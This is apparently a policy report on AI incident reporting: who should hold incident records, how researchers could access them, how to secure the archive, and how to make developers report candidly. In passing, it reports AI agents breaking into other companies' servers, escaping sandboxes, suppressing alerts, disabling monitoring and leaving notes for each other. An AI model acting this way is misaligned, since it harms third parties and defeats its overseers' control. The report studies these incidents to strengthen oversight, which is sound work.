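An emergency services office starts out with more expertise in wildfires than in language models. New York has tried to solve a similar problem by pairing DIGIT with a new centre at Binghamton University, which has $55 million in donations and capital and will evaluate advanced AI systems independently, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. California can hire experts, and one researcher who co-wrote *Trust but Verify*, the study of SB 53 by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, has since joined the Office of Emergency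 Services. Another co-writer has gone to Anthropic, and a member of the study's advisory group has gone to OpenAI. Nothing suggests that these moves affected the study, but they show how few people understand both the technology and the law. A custodian's analysts may hesitate to offend a company that could be their next employer. A compulsory gap between working for the custodian and working for a developer would reduce this risk, but it would also make recruiting harder.

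Lack of permanence has been a problem for federal custodians. In 2024, Castro's *Tracking AI Incidents and Vulnerabilities* urged Congress to give a national incident database to the AI Safety Institute at NIST. The Trump administration has since renamed the institute twice, and it is now called CAISSI. Kolt and colleagues relied partly on an executive order by President Biden that required developers to send safety information to the federal government. President Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office.

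A statute is harder to undo than an executive order, but Congress can still override a state statute. The FRONTIER Act would do so, as would a draft bill that Anthropic has shared with members of Congress. Under Anthropic's draft, developers would report major incidents to the Department of Commerce, and only that department could ask a judge to halt a dangerous model, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). A department that can take a developer to court has good reason to read the reports carefully. But the president can dismiss the department's head at will, and no other agency could suspend a model if the department chose not to act.

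Some proposals would put the records in a government office with no regulatory role. The Federation of American Scientists wants a voluntary federal hub and argues that many agencies are already equipped to handle sensitive data. Americans for Responsible Innovation supports a similar hub in *Establishing an AI Incident Reporting Database* (2025). In Britain, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, suggested a pilot database inside the government's technology department. Companies might speak more freely to such an office, but ministers would still control its staff and budget.

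### A security agency

*A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (Ortega, 2025) treats incident reporting as a matter of national security. Before releasing a model, a developer would write a "national security case", a structured argument that the model poses no unacceptable risk of, say, a large cyberattack. Any event that weakened a claim in that argument would count as an incident, and the developer would have to notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering it. The agency could then demand access to the model and its technical documents, work out the cause, and require all relevant developers to change their security procedures. Ortega models each step on American rules for nuclear power, aviation or dangerous biological research.

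An agency that already handles secrets is an obvious candidate to hold the records. It has vetted staff and closed networks, and it may hold intelligence that shows whether a foreign government was involved. The United States has been moving toward this arrangement since October 2026. A Pentagon official is designing the federal reporting process, and the NSA is among the recipients of voluntary reports.

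Such agencies also have their own interests in what an incident archive contains. The NSA looks for software flaws partly to spy with them, and the US government has a formal process for deciding whether to tell a manufacturer about a flaw or keep it for use. The archive would include many flaws that AI agents had discovered. The Pentagon also buys AI systems from several of the companies whose failures it would be recording.

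Outsiders would also struggle to tell whether a security agency was doing the job well. In August 2026 the White House presented its plan for overseeing the most powerful models to selected companies but did not let them scan or photograph the document, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). That version included no process for public incident reporting. Ortega's scheme has a different gap. It covers only publicly released models, so it would have applied to GPT-5.6 Sol but not to the research model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face.

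### An independent body or a federation

An independent statutory body would have its own founding law, a protected budget and a head whom ministers could not easily dismiss. National statistics offices are the nearest existing model. The UK Statistics Authority, for example, answers to Parliament rather than to a minister. Such protection has limits. In August 2025, President Trump fired the commissioner of the US Bureau of Labor Statistics hours after it published weak employment figures.

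Proposals for a safety-data custodian modelled on public-policy evidence bodies, such as Britain's What Works centres, are hard to find on the EA Forum and LessWrong, where people have debated AI safety for years. The closest is an EA Forum post, *Towards evidence gap maps for AI safety*. It borrows a tool from the Cochrane and Campbell Collaborations, which review research in medicine and social policy. An evidence gap map is a grid showing which questions researchers have studied and which they have neglected. The post argues that such a map is quicker to build than a full review and easier for decision-makers to read. One reader replied that the maps are useful when a field is settled enough to agree on which outcomes to measure. The map would sort published studies and hold no incident data, but a custodian would also have difficulty sorting its files without that agreement.

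Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* describes a possible network of research institutes at universities or nonprofits, with their own computing resources and stable funding. It notes that METR receives early access to models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and computing credits from the developers it works with. An evaluator in that position has to stay on reasonable terms with the companies it examines, but a body with a legal right to the records would not.

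The main drawback of an independent body is that no government has created one for AI. It would have to recruit specialists at public-sector salaries, build secure systems and earn companies' trust before it was of much use.

A federation avoids waiting for a single new institution, but people use the word in two senses. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, proposes a "federated" framework in which a central authority sets minimum requirements and various agencies or private organisations adapt and apply them. The framework is "hybrid" because it combines mandatory reports from companies, voluntary reports, and reports from the public and journalists. CSET wants all of these to go to an independent external organisation, but leaves open whether that is a government agency, a professional association or an oversight body.

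In the other kind of federation, many organisations keep their own databases and link them. The founders of the AI Incident Database wanted companies and governments to collect and share data this way. After eight years, the organisation admits, this has not happened as hoped, and the companies best placed to catalogue incidents are not sharing them. Without common rules, linked databases can also be incomplete and hard to combine. CSET found that voluntary reporting in American healthcare missed incidents and produced data that analysts could not compare. A federation of linked databases therefore probably needs the central minimum rules as well.

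| Custodian | Independence from developers | Technical skill | Security | Permanence | Political exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer with a duty to grant access | None | Highest | No extra copy, but only as good as the developer's defences | Ends if the company does | Low |
| Industry body | Low | High | Depends on its members | Members can leave | Low |
| Regulator | Fairly high | Still building | Ordinary government systems | Lasts as long as its law | High |
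| Security agency | Moderate, as the government is also a customer | High on cyberattacks, lower on AI training | Highest | High | High, and hard for outsiders to see |
| Independent statutory body | Highest | Has to build it | Has to build it | High once established | Lower than other public bodies |
| Linked databases | Mixed | Mixed | No single target, but many entrances | Survives the loss of a member | Spread across several governments |

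These ratings are judgements, and a well-run regulator would score higher than a badly run independent body on most of them. But no candidate is good at everything, which is a reason to divide the work. Developers could keep the raw logs under a preservation duty, with hashes stored outside the company. An independent statutory body could hold copies of the evidence from serious incidents and decide who may read the rest. The regulator would still receive urgent notices, and a security agency would receive details of flaws that attackers could use at once. Kolt and colleagues similarly suggest that cybersecurity and biosecurity agencies may be better recipients than a single government office for information in their own fields.

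Until the independent body exists, a regulator could hold that body's share of the records. The original law should require the regulator to transfer them once the body is set up, because government offices rarely give up their files voluntarily.

### Three ways to let people use sensitive data

For decades, statistics offices and drug regulators have let people analyse private records but not take them away. Three of their systems could serve as models for handling AI incident records.

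Britain's Office for National Statistics developed the "Five Safes" in the early 2000s, and secure research environments in many countries now use them. A researcher who wants to study, for instance, individual tax or health records has to satisfy five conditions:

- Safe project: A panel agrees that the study serves the public and needs this data.
- Safe people: The researcher completes training, obtains accreditation and accepts legal penalties for misuse.
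- Safe setting: The researcher works on a locked-down system that does not allow copying or downloading.
- Safe data: The custodian removes names and any details the study doesn't need.
- Safe outputs: Staff check each table and graph before it leaves the system. A common rule is to refuse any figure that describes fewer than ten people.

The first three conditions transfer well. An approved researcher could study whether agents given impossible tasks are more likely to leave their sandboxes by reading transcripts from several developers in one secure room. The room would need a lot of computing power and its own AI model to help read them, because sending one developer's transcripts to a model on another developer's servers would defeat the room's purpose.

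The last two conditions are much harder to meet. A statistics office can hide one person among millions, but the Forum has fewer than ten frontier developers as members, so no table about them could pass the usual test. Even totals can reveal too much. Suppose three developers report 50, 2 and 1 control incidents, and the custodian publishes only the total of 53. The second developer can subtract its own 2 and learn that the other two had 51 between them. If it knows that the third runs few tests, it can guess the first's figure quite accurately.

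Researchers can also carry information out in their heads. Someone who remembers how an agent got past a monitor may know enough to repeat it, while one remembered line of a tax file reveals little. A custodian of AI records would therefore have to vet researchers more strictly than a statistics office does, and withhold working exploits unless a project needed them.

The planned US National Secure Data Service would let researchers combine records held by different agencies. To find out whether a training scheme raised people's earnings, for example, a researcher needs one agency's list of participants and another's earnings records. The Commission on Evidence-Based Policymaking, which Congress had set up, recommended the service in 2017. Under its plan, the service would first check that the project was lawful and useful. It would then link the necessary records temporarily and give approved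 researchers secure access for statistical purposes only, without building a permanent warehouse of personal data. In 2022, Congress authorised only a demonstration project, at the National Science Foundation.

Temporary linking would suit incidents that involve two companies. In the Hugging Face case, a neutral office that could compare both companies' records might have connected them before 20 July. Government agencies can match people by social security number, but a developer's log and a victim's log share no such identifier unless every outgoing connection carries a run ID. Agencies also keep tax and benefit records for their own reasons, whereas a developer may delete its logs before anybody asks to link them, so this model depends on a duty to preserve them. The limit to statistical purposes would also be awkward, because the regulator could not use a linked record to penalise anyone.

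In the third system, Sentinel, the data never move. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US drug regulator, uses it to look for side effects in the records of insurers and health systems:

1. The FDA asks a question, such as whether people who start a new blood thinner bleed more often than people who start an old one.
2. A coordinating centre turns the question into a computer program. The program works everywhere because all participants have converted their records into one common format.
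3. Each participant runs the program on its own servers.
4. Each participant checks the results and sends back summary figures, generally without any patient's record.
5. The centre combines the figures for the FDA.

In 2012, after receiving many reports of bleeding in patients on dabigatran, a new blood thinner, the FDA used a pilot version of the system to compare it with warfarin, the older drug. Bleeding rates appeared to be no higher among new users of dabigatran than among new users of warfarin.

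An AI regulator could similarly ask every developer how many agent runs it had in the past year and how many of those contacted an address outside their permitted list. Each developer would return two numbers and keep its training methods and customers' prompts on its own servers.

Sentinel's participants do not make the drugs. An insurer has no particular reason to hide the side effects of dabigatran, but a developer answering the AI query would be reporting on itself and could leave out the worst runs before it executed the program. Lodged hashes would help because an auditor could compare the runs the developer logged at the time with the runs it later searched, and repeat the query on a sample. Developers would also have to agree on a common log format, which insurers found easier because they already used standard billing codes.

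A query also finds only what someone has thought to ask about. In June 2026, no regulator would have asked whether agents were leaving each other notes in a package store. Someone has to read transcripts to find surprises like that, so queries would complement a secure research room but could not replace it.

### One record and four readers

Kolt and colleagues propose "differential disclosure", in which different readers receive different parts of the same information. Government would see everything, including how a developer trains its models. Other developers and independent experts would see risks, incidents and safeguards, but not a model's architecture, training methods, computing power or data.

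Applied to the Hugging Face breach, and supposing that neither company had gone public, a custodian might divide the record like this:

| Part of the record | Regulator | Rival developer | Approved researcher | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | All names | "A developer" and "a platform company" | Code numbers | "A developer" and "a platform company" |
| Course of the attack | Full timeline with server and account names | Techniques in order, with signs to look for in its own logs | Full timeline with codes in place of names | One-page summary |
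| Flaws in Artifactory | Full details | Enough to protect its own systems | Type of flaw | Type of flaw, once a fix is available |
| Agent transcripts | All | Short excerpts | All relevant ones, in a secure room, without credentials | A few quotations |
| Training | Which runs rewarded agents for getting round obstacles, and how | That some runs did so | That some runs did so, and how often | That some runs did so |
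| Alert of 27 June | The alert, the decision and who had authority to make it | What the alert showed and why the run continued | The same, with staff identified by role | That staff saw an alert and let the run continue |

The training row is the hardest to get right. Kolt and colleagues would reserve training methods for government, but they concede that information about development and information about risks overlap a good deal. The overlap matters here because a rival trying to avoid the same failure most needs to know that rewards in training may have encouraged it. The table therefore allows rivals to see that fact but not the method, so they can check their own training runs for the same problem.

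Even with the names removed, a competitor's engineers would probably recognise OpenAI within minutes, because few companies could run a hacking benchmark on that scale. Kolt and colleagues acknowledge that readers may be able to infer a developer's identity from the evaluations it ran. The custodian could obscure the number of agents and the name of the test, but each change would make the record less useful. It is more realistic to assume that rivals will guess the developer's identity, and to forbid them to use what they learn for marketing or recruitment. The Forum's agreement, which lists permitted uses, is a good model for that rule.

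Under Kolt and colleagues' principle of reciprocity, only developers that contribute information would receive any. This gives companies a reason to join and stops others from benefiting without contributing. The principle works for general lessons but would be a mistake for urgent warnings. If a small developer contributes nothing but uses the same faulty version of Artifactory, withholding the details would endanger its customers and anyone its agents might attack.

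Researchers would see more of the transcripts than rival developers would, because researchers work in a controlled room and have no competing product. This reasoning fails for a researcher who also consults for a developer, so the custodian should ask about consulting work before granting access and withhold the files of that developer's competitors.

What the public can read depends on who decides what is too dangerous to publish. Accascina would keep individual reports confidential and publish the lessons by default, with exceptions that are narrow, documented, open to review and limited in time. The developer could correct errors and point out specific dangers, but would not make the final decision. In the Hugging Face record, the custodian might state in the public entry that it was withholding details of the flaw until 1 October because no fix was available. On that date it would have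 to publish them or give a new reason, which could not be embarrassment to OpenAI.

### A target for thieves

A central archive of AI failures would be worth stealing because it would describe how agents escaped, which monitors missed them and which tricks still work. Kolt and colleagues warn that criminals could intercept such information and that its intended recipients might misuse it. Hoefer notes that reports become more sensitive as they become more useful.

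Governments have failed to secure comparable material before. In January 2024, hackers broke into a CISA system that held American chemical plants' assessments of their own security weaknesses. The agency found no evidence that the hackers had copied anything, but warned the companies that the hackers might have seen their files. In 2017, a group called the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools that experts traced to the NSA. Within weeks, attackers had built one of the tools into WannaCry, a worm that disrupted hospitals across Britain. The second case weighs especially against entrusting the archive to a security agency.

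A newer danger is that AI agents might break into the archive. Agents that would break into Hugging Face for clues about a scorer would find much better clues in records of how developers catch misbehaving agents. Developers might also train future models on leaked records.

Developers already hold this information on their own servers, some of which agents have taken over, and a custodian could easily guard its files better. That doesn't answer the objection, because a custodian adds a second place to steal from without removing the first. It also puts every developer's weaknesses in one place, so one successful break-in would reveal them all.

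A better reply is for the custodian to hold less data. It could keep an index of all incidents, with the type of failure and the lodged hashes, while the developers keep the logs. A thief who took the index would learn, for example, that a monitor had missed an agent in March, but not how to repeat the failure. Adam Thierer, a critic of broad reporting schemes quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support*, would rather concentrate on critical incidents involving very specific capabilities. He has other reasons, but a narrower collection would also be easier to protect from theft.

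The custodian would still need full copies for the few incidents under serious investigation, since a developer under suspicion should not hold the only evidence. It could keep these copies on machines with no network connection, encrypt each case with a different key and require two people to open a file. This would slow investigators down, but they would use the files over months, and urgent warnings would already have gone out through a separate channel.

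Delay also makes stolen records less useful to a thief, because a flaw has little value once everyone has fixed it. The custodian should not rely on this too heavily, because fixes can take time to reach everyone. Microsoft released a fix for the flaw behind WannaCry two months before the worm spread, but many organisations had not installed it. Weaknesses in AI models may last even longer, since a developer often cannot remove one without retraining the model, and the same attack may work on a competitor's model.

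The objection is therefore strong against pooling raw logs, working exploits and model weights from every developer, but weak against a central index with a small offline vault. Collecting nothing would also leave each developer to discover the same weaknesses through its own incidents.

A custodian should hire people to attack its systems, both by hand and with AI agents, before it accepts its first report. It should also have to meet the same notification deadlines as the developers, so that every company whose records are exposed in a break-in hears about it within 72 hours.

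## Getting developers to report candidly

A custodian can learn only from the incidents reported to it, and each report can lose a developer customers or money, or expose it to a lawsuit. Making reports compulsory does not remove these risks. A reluctant developer can still interpret the reporting threshold narrowly, describe incidents vaguely, or avoid looking for them.

### Why a company might keep quiet

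Few companies contribute to the AI Incident Database. Its founder, McGregor (2026), mainly blames tort law, under which people sue for harm done to them, in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*. A claimant has to show a harm, and a company's incident file lists harms, as described by the people who best understand the causes. In an American lawsuit each side can demand relevant documents from the other, so an engineer's honest account may become the claimant's strongest evidence. McGregor expects the risk to grow. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, while about 2,000 similar suits awaited the outcome.

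Many companies therefore collect what McGregor calls "incident analogues", such as bug reports and user complaints, which help engineers without recording that anyone suffered harm. He advises companies to have their lawyers turn incidents into engineering requirements without adding liability. After the Hugging Face breach, one such requirement might have barred agents in separate tests from sharing a package store. That would have fixed the fault at one company, but nobody outside it would have learned why the rule existed.

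Trade secrets are another worry, since a full account of a failed training run may reveal how a company trains its models. xAI has raised a related objection in court, challenging a California law that requires developers to publish information about their training data. A precedent called *Zauderer* gives American governments fairly wide latitude to make businesses disclose plain facts. According to LawAI, a legal research institute, xAI wants courts to limit the precedent to disclosures that prevent deceptive advertising, or to speech that proposes a sale. LawAI warns that this would call SB 53 and the RAISE Act into question. A duty to report confidentially to a government office might be easier to defend than a duty to publish, but xAI's case would not settle that.

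Security staff have their own objection to detailed reports, because every extra copy is one more that somebody could steal.

Bad publicity matters more to a company that is about to sell shares. Anthropic filed for a stock market listing in October 2026, the same month it disclosed the visa applications and the false police tip. A listing also makes withholding incidents riskier, because investors can sue a company that hid something important from them.

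Competition law discourages companies from telling each other about failures. Three federal departments run a programme called Gold Eagle, in which AI developers and security firms voluntarily share newly discovered vulnerabilities and information about how models behave. FDD, a Washington think tank, warns that companies will hesitate to take part if sharing creates liability, antitrust concerns or reputational damage (FDD, 2026). If three rivals shared findings about a training method that made agents deceptive, and all then dropped it, a competition lawyer might worry that this looked like an agreement not to compete. That worry hardly applies when one company reports to a regulator.

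Industry groups complain most loudly about paperwork. The Information Technology Industry Council, whose members include Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft, told the White House in 2025 that a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks had created a burdensome system. It wanted defenders to deal with threats instead of "navigating a web of regulatory regimes", according to Computer Weekly's *US trade body calls on Washington to cut cyber red tape*. Leading the Future, a political fund whose donors include OpenAI's Greg Brockman, ran a campaign in November 2025 to defeat the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. *November 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and Lennett, 2025) quotes the fund's claim that such state laws would "slow American progress" and help China win the AI race. The fund was attacking more than incident reporting, since the bill at that time would also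 have banned the release of some models.

Developers do not always resist regulation. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, points out that OpenAI departed from the usual assumption that companies oppose regulation when it asked for additions to SB 53 in August. A company that has already disclosed its failures stands to benefit from a rule that makes its rivals disclose theirs.

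The most awkward reason for developers to keep quiet is that those who search harder for incidents find more to report. If Anthropic had never searched its old test runs, it would have had no intrusions from them to disclose and might have looked safer.

### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco for unfair competition and public nuisance, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). Bonta alleges that OpenAI competed unfairly by misleading people about the safety of its testing and by letting its agents enter other organisations' systems without permission. In California, a public nuisance is a harm to a community or a considerable number of people. The state wants court orders restraining OpenAI, civil penalties, and any profits OpenAI made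 through the alleged misconduct.

Much of the evidence in California's lawsuit against OpenAI came from the company itself. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that the complaint draws on OpenAI's own disclosures, some of them voluntary. According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), Attorney General Rob Bonta cites an October report in which OpenAI said that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. He also cites a later OpenAI research report that found models become harder to supervise as they become more capable.

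The most quoted number in the case also came from OpenAI, which told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, more than it had disclosed publicly. Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents" in a statement quoted in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. IBTimes UK cautions that these are cases OpenAI reported, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

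A lawyer at a rival company could easily conclude from the lawsuit against OpenAI that the company would have faced less legal risk if it had investigated and published less. OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the suit seemed to single out the company over a problem that every major AI developer had identified. Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed break-ins by their models, and the complaint names neither as a defendant.

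But parts of the suit would also make it risky for developers to stay silent. Bonta's office says nobody knows the full scale of the problem because OpenAI has not answered its detailed questions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without* (2026). NPR reports that the state also accuses OpenAI of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the attorney general. The unfair competition claim depends partly on a gap between what OpenAI said about its testing and what happened during it, and a company that hides incidents while advertising its caution widens that gap.

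No court has ruled on any of this, and the cost to OpenAI is hard to estimate. The state asks for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation by each of the two OpenAI companies named in the suit, the penalty would be 80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. But a court could count violations differently, and an order restricting how OpenAI tests its models could cost far more. At least eight other states were already suing OpenAI over harm they attribute to ChatGPT, so its lawyers also have to consider how a document written for one case would look in another.

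### A reporting decision in numbers

Suppose a developer discovers that one of its agents entered another company's server, and nobody else has noticed. In this invented example, reporting the incident would cost the developer $5 million in legal fees, lost sales and repairs to its reputation. Concealing it would cost $21 million if somebody found out. The chance of discovery is 20 per cent, so concealment has an expected cost of 0.2 × $21 million = $4.2 million. A company that considered only these costs would conceal the incident and expect to save $800,000.

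| Change | Cost of reporting | Expected cost of concealment | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $5m | 20% × $21m = $4.2m | Conceal |
| Extra fine of $1m for concealment | $5m | 20% × $22m = $4.4m | Conceal |
| Extra fine of $10m for concealment | $5m | 20% × $31m = $6.2m | Report |
| Safe harbour that saves a prompt reporter $2m | $3m | 20% × $21m = $4.2m | Report |
| Audits that raise the chance of discovery to 30% | $5m | 30% × $21m = $6.3m | Report |

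An extra fine of $1 million, the most that California can impose for a violation, makes almost no difference, because the company expects to pay it only one time in five. To change the company's decision, a legislature would need to add more than $4 million to the cost of discovery, cut the cost of reporting by more than $800,000, or raise the chance of discovery above about 24 per cent (5 ÷ 21).

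Two small changes can together make reporting cheaper than concealment, even if neither would alone. If a safe harbour saves the company $500,000, reporting costs $4.5 million, which is still more than the $4.2 million cost of concealment. If audits instead raise the chance of discovery to 22 per cent, concealment costs $4.62 million, which is still less than the $5 million cost of reporting. With both changes, reporting costs $4.5 million and concealment costs $4.62 million.

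The example assumes the company has already found the incident, but a company can also choose not to look. Suppose a developer that did not know about the intrusion would pay only $12 million if someone else discovered it, because nobody could accuse the developer of a cover-up. Not knowing then has an expected cost of 0.2 × $12 million = $2.4 million, which is less than the cost of reporting even with the $2 million safe harbour. A safe harbour that persuades companies to report what they know may therefore do nothing to make them search for incidents, and a legislature would have to require monitoring separately.

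The model also leaves out losses to anyone other than the developer. If the agent left a stolen password where other agents could find it, the server's owner might lose $50 million, and the developer wouldn't count that loss unless the owner sued. This is the main argument for requiring developers to report even when reporting costs them more than staying silent.

Nobody at a real company knows the chance that an unreported incident will be discovered, and that chance tends to rise over time as staff leave, victims check their logs and researchers search the internet. Some recent incidents at AI companies came to light only because independent researchers found them, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. A manager who expects to change jobs within a year may care little about whether an incident is discovered two years after that. Many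 employees would also report an incident because they think it right, even if hiding it seemed more advantageous.

A company can also file a report that is prompt, accurate and nearly useless, which still counts as reporting in the model. A regulator that wants candour has to make the protection it offers depend on what the report contains as well as on whether the company files one.

### How pilots report their own mistakes

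In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching an airport near Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same mistake on the same approach. United had warned its own pilots, but no system existed to warn pilots at other airlines.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a confidential reporting programme the following year, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA took over collecting the reports and created the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). The FAA pays for the system, but NASA cannot punish pilots and has no airline to protect.

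Pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew, mechanics and others can all send reports. The process works like this:

1. The reporter describes what happened and gives a name and contact details on a separate strip of the form.
2. Analysts with aviation experience read the report, and may phone the reporter to ask for details.
3. If the report describes a continuing danger, such as a misleading runway sign, NASA sends an alert, without the reporter's name, to whoever can fix it.
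4. NASA stamps the identification strip with the date and returns it to the reporter, who can later use it as proof of having filed.
5. Analysts remove names, airlines and other identifying details, then add the report to a public database. An entry gives the month and a six-hour period instead of the exact date and time.

This de-identification, the removal of details that would show who filed a report or whom it concerns, is one of two protections. The other is a limited waiver of sanctions. If the FAA learns of a violation from another source and finds the pilot at fault, it will still record the violation but will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence, provided that:

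- the pilot sent the report within ten days of the violation, or of learning about it;
- the violation was inadvertent;
- it did not involve a crime, an accident, or a lack of qualification or competence; and
- the FAA has not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years.

FAA rules also bar the agency from using the reports themselves as evidence against a pilot, unless they concern accidents or crimes. NASA passes those reports to the authorities with the reporter's name attached.

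ASRS does not protect a pilot who crashes a plane or breaks a rule on purpose, so its waiver is much narrower than the phrase "no-blame reporting" suggests. McGregor says aviation treats the first occurrence of a bad event as "an opportunity to learn, not an occasion for punishment". That is right for many near misses, but not for crashes or deliberate violations.

People in aviation evidently trust the system. NASA has received more than two million reports since 1976, and now gets around 100,000 in a normal year. It says it has never revealed a reporter's identity. ASRS alerts have led airports, manufacturers and the FAA to fix particular hazards. It is much harder to show how many accidents ASRS has prevented, because better engines, radar and training, among other changes, also made flying safer over the same decades.

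In 1987, Michal Tamuz, who studies how organisations learn from near-accidents, published some of the most useful evidence about why people report. After the FAA began using computers to detect planes flying too close together, pilots sent ASRS more reports of the kinds of errors the computers could catch. The waiver became more valuable to them once they expected the FAA to find out anyway. In terms of the invented example, the higher chance of discovery and the smaller penalty for reporting worked together to encourage reports.

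### What AI companies could copy

ASRS protects individuals, but most of the harmful consequences in the example fall on a company. An engineer at a frontier developer has no federal licence to lose, so the person who let the test continue on 27 June would have more reason to fear a manager or a subpoena. A similar system for AI would have to forbid employers from punishing staff for honest reports, and the reports would have to go to a body with no enforcement role. That body would find it much harder than NASA does to hide the source of a report, because there are so few frontier developers.

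The FAA has another programme that is closer to what developers want. An airline that discovers its own violation, such as a missed inspection by its mechanics, can disclose it voluntarily. The FAA generally closes the case without a fine if the violation was inadvertent and the airline reports it before the agency learns of it, stops it immediately and carries out a lasting fix that the FAA accepts. The airline can't report anonymously.

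AI legislators could copy both aviation schemes. Engineers would send confidential accounts of near misses to a neutral body, and companies would disclose incidents to the regulator in return for reduced penalties. Radar, controllers and other crews often detect a pilot's mistake, but an AI developer is often the only witness to what its agents did. A company that doesn't expect to be caught has less reason to disclose an incident in return for a reduced penalty.

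### A duty that regulators barely enforced

The law requires reports on many drug trials, but regulators rarely punish anyone for failing to file one. Companies and universities once published favourable results much more often than disappointing ones, which made treatments look better than they were. Congress responded in 2007 with a law requiring the sponsors of many trials to post their results on a public website, usually within a year of the trial's main completion date. Sponsors that don't can be fined more than $10,000 a day.

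In a 2020 paper in *The Lancet*, Nicholas DeVito, Seb Bacon and Ben Goldacre checked 4,209 trials whose results were due under the law. Sponsors had posted results for 64 per cent of the trials, and had met the deadline for 41 per cent. The FDA can fine sponsors that miss the deadline, but it had not fined any. A sponsor that ignored the deadline for a year could in principle be fined more than $3.6 million, but if it saw no chance of a fine, it would expect to pay nothing.

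The European Union had a similar rule, and Goldacre and colleagues found in 2018 that sponsors had reported about half of the 7,274 trials whose results were due. Companies had reported 68 per cent of theirs, while universities, hospitals and other non-commercial sponsors had reported 11 per cent. Large drug companies have staff dedicated to dealing with regulators, and they need the same regulators to approve their next product. Many university researchers had probably never heard of the rule. Frontier developers are more like the drug companies in this respect, which is a reason to expect them to comply better than the average trial sponsor.

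Many of those results would probably never have appeared without the law, so the studies do not show that mandates are useless. Modest pressure also helped. Goldacre's group named the sponsors of overdue trials on a website, and British universities improved quickly after a parliamentary committee began asking them about their overdue trials. When the FDA later sent warning letters, most recipients posted the missing results. A regulator may not need many fines if it follows up every missing report and companies believe a fine could come next.

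Researchers could measure these failures only because sponsors must register a trial when it starts. Anyone can then count the registered trials that have no posted results. Incidents have no equivalent list, so a low number of reports is weak evidence that few incidents occurred. A register of large training and testing runs, though it wouldn't list incidents, would let a regulator choose a run and ask the developer what went wrong in it before the developer had decided whether anything was reportable.

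### The task force's advice on liability

The White House's Super Intelligence Force discussed legal protection at a meeting on 12 November 2026, and news reports differ on whom it wants to protect. Shorouk News, an Egyptian newspaper, relays a Bloomberg report based on an unnamed official. In that account, task force members advised federal agencies to limit liability for cybersecurity incidents for the next 12 months, with a possible extension, to encourage AI companies to report serious incidents. But according to Geller, in *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks*, the task force wants agencies to refrain from enforcement against companies that suffer cyberattacks because AI overwhelmed their defences.

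Geller's account is better supported. He quotes the task force's reference to organisations that "only a short time ago had reasonable protections in place", which describes victims. According to the Reuters report carried by CNA, the administration's statement covered two separate subjects. One was progress towards national standards for developers to report safety incidents. The other was how to encourage providers of critical infrastructure, such as banks and energy companies, to reveal vulnerabilities and attacks without fear of legal consequences. The statement connects legal protection only with the infrastructure providers.

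The advice therefore protects companies attacked with AI, and it protects AI developers only if they are attacked themselves. Hugging Face might have benefited from it in July, but OpenAI would have received no protection for reporting what its agents had done. The 12-month figure comes only from the official in Bloomberg's report, so it is less certain than the rest.

This also means that the administration has not softened its position on developers as much as Bloomberg's account suggests. In October the task force's chair, Jay Clayton, said of AI products that hack websites, "If your product does that, you are responsible" (MeriTalk, *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*, 2026), and the November statement does not withdraw that.

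Even victims would get limited protection, because advice to federal agencies does not bind state attorneys general or stop customers from suing. Infobae's *El grupo de asesores de IA de Trump busca que bancos* (2026) notes that the statement leaves unclear which industries would have to report, whether reporting would be voluntary, and whether the new protection would replace or extend the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which was due to expire in December 2026. SC Media's *Expiration of CISA 2015 would undermine AI action plan*, by a security company's chief legal officer, describes how the 2015 law protects companies that share defensive tactics and threat indicators, the technical traces of an attack. An account of why staff let a dangerous test continue is neither a defensive tactic nor a threat indicator, so renewing the law would do little for candour at AI developers.

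Relief for victims could still indirectly make developers more honest. A bank that isn't afraid of its regulator is more likely to reveal that an unknown agent got into its network, and investigators may then trace the agent to a developer that had said nothing. If this raised the chance of discovery in the example from 20 to 25 per cent, concealment would cost $5.25 million on average, and the developer would do better to report.

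McGregor also wants governments to begin with security incidents, for political reasons. Officials and companies have exchanged information about software flaws for decades, while a government that collects data about harm increases the liabilities of powerful companies. He thinks H.R. 9333, a House bill introduced in June 2026, could start this way, with definitions and voluntary reports, and expand later. Starting with security would cover the Hugging Face breach but would probably miss the visa applications, because the model didn't hack anything in that case.

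### Does protection shield negligence?

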